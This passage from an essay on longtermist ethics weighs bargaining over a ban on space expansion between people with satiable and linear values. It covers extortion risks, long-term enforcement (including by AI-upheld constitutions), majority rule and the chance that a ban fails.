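The disagreement comes later, when the ban is due to end. At a 2% risk, people with satiable values would rather keep the ban, because keeping it gives them 0.99 and ending it gives them 0.98. The difference is small, but the other group cannot make up for it by offering them more resources. People who already have 99% of what they want can gain at most another 1%, so nothing they are offered could compensate them for a risk greater than 1%. Bostrom and colleagues think people who bear the risks of a new technology should share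 in its benefits. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who would be exposed to the danger of superintelligence without having heard of it. A share of the benefits can compensate her if she is poor, but it does much less for someone who already has almost everything they want.

People with linear values can still offer safety by agreeing not to expand until the risk falls below 1%. Ending the ban at that point benefits both groups, and the linear side loses little by waiting. This only works if people can get the risk that low and agree on how to measure it. If the risk always stays above 1%, the satiable side will never have a reason to end the ban.

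The bargain also leaves out people who care mainly about their own lives. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, some people may die of ageing unless new technology arrives soon, so its speed matters a great deal to them. They don't benefit from an expansion a million years from now unless they live to see it. Their interests favor a narrow ban that covers settlement but not medicine. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests roughly this, a temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space. The safety of a narrow ban depends on whether the technologies that prolong life are also the dangerous ones.

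Delay also helps someone who is unsure what is valuable. Suppose that going ahead carries a 60% risk of extinction that nobody can reduce. If the three views have equal credence and are scaled to give extinction and the best future the same values, a permanent ban is worth 0.53 and going ahead is worth 0.40. If a temporary ban gave people time to discover which view is right, they would go ahead under the linear view and keep the ban otherwise, for an expected value of 0.67. But Forethought doubts that reflection will bring people to agree. People who start with similar views may move further apart the longer they reflect, and some will not want to act on the results.

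### When and with whom to bargain

Forethought notes that people whose personal wants level off might now accept a bargain that gives them a comfortable life, which most of them lack. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be the ones that never level off, and satisfying those would take a large part of the universe. People with linear values should therefore prefer to agree on the terms of expansion early.

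Trade helps much less when both sides have insatiable values. If one group wants to fill the galaxies with bliss and another wants to fill them with knowledge, they might agree to create minds that have both. But on a linear view, the best use of resources is probably very specific, so a shared use would be much worse for at least one side. Similar groups may find it harder to make a deal. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have less to gain from trading with each other than either has from trading with an environmentalist who wants to protect nature.

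Bargaining also gives people a reason to misrepresent their values. Someone with satiable values could claim to have linear ones to be offered more. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states more generally that any method of combining values that always avoids wasted gains is vulnerable to lying, unless one party dictates the result.

### Threats, enforcement and bans that cannot be undone

Trade between groups with different values makes extortion possible. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Bob must either risk the animals suffering or give Alice resources that she will spend on things he considers worthless.

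People with satiable values are particularly exposed to threats. If goods and harms each have their own limit, one star system of suffering can destroy about half the value of a perfect universe. Carrying out such a threat would take 10⁻²² of the available resources. Forethought concludes that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future on many views. It also doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats. A permanent ban on expansion keeps everyone within one solar system, where a threatener has far fewer resources and other people can more easily intervene. Someone with satiable values could therefore reasonably refuse to trade even if expansion carried no risk of extinction.

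Any bargain also needs someone to enforce it over a very long time. Forethought expects advanced AI to make contracts reliable without the parties having to trust each other. *Beyond Existential Risk* cites an argument by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman that AI systems could uphold a constitution indefinitely, since they can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and check that their goals have not changed. Such a system could guarantee that a ban ends on time, but it could also make the ban permanent. A civilization whose ban covers advanced AI would have to rely on human institutions. Bostrom and colleagues mention intensive global surveillance as one way to suppress a dangerous technology. The people who ran it would gain power they might not give up.

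Majority rule is another obstacle, because Forethought warns that most voters could ban things they don't especially value but that a minority values highly. Expansion is a good example. Once the solar system is prosperous, most people may have no personal reason to leave it, and a minority with linear values might never win the vote to lift a ban on it.

*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends reauthorization clauses for major international laws, including those on resources in space. Under such a clause, a ban lapses unless people renew it, so its supporters must persuade others each time. This protects the minority, but a ban might lapse too easily, while the danger remains.

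Small chances of failure add up over a long ban. If people review the ban every century, and each review has a one in 10,000 chance of making it permanent, there is a 63% chance that it becomes permanent within a million years. For people with linear values, that risk is over 3,000 times as bad as the loss of galaxies from waiting. Likewise, if each review has a one in 10,000 chance of ending the ban too early, the ban probably won't last the million years. A thousand-year ban has only ten reviews, so the chance of each kind of failure is about 0.1%. People with linear values would lose only a small share of the galaxies by waiting a million years, but no institution has shown that it can keep a ban both firm and reversible for even a thousand.
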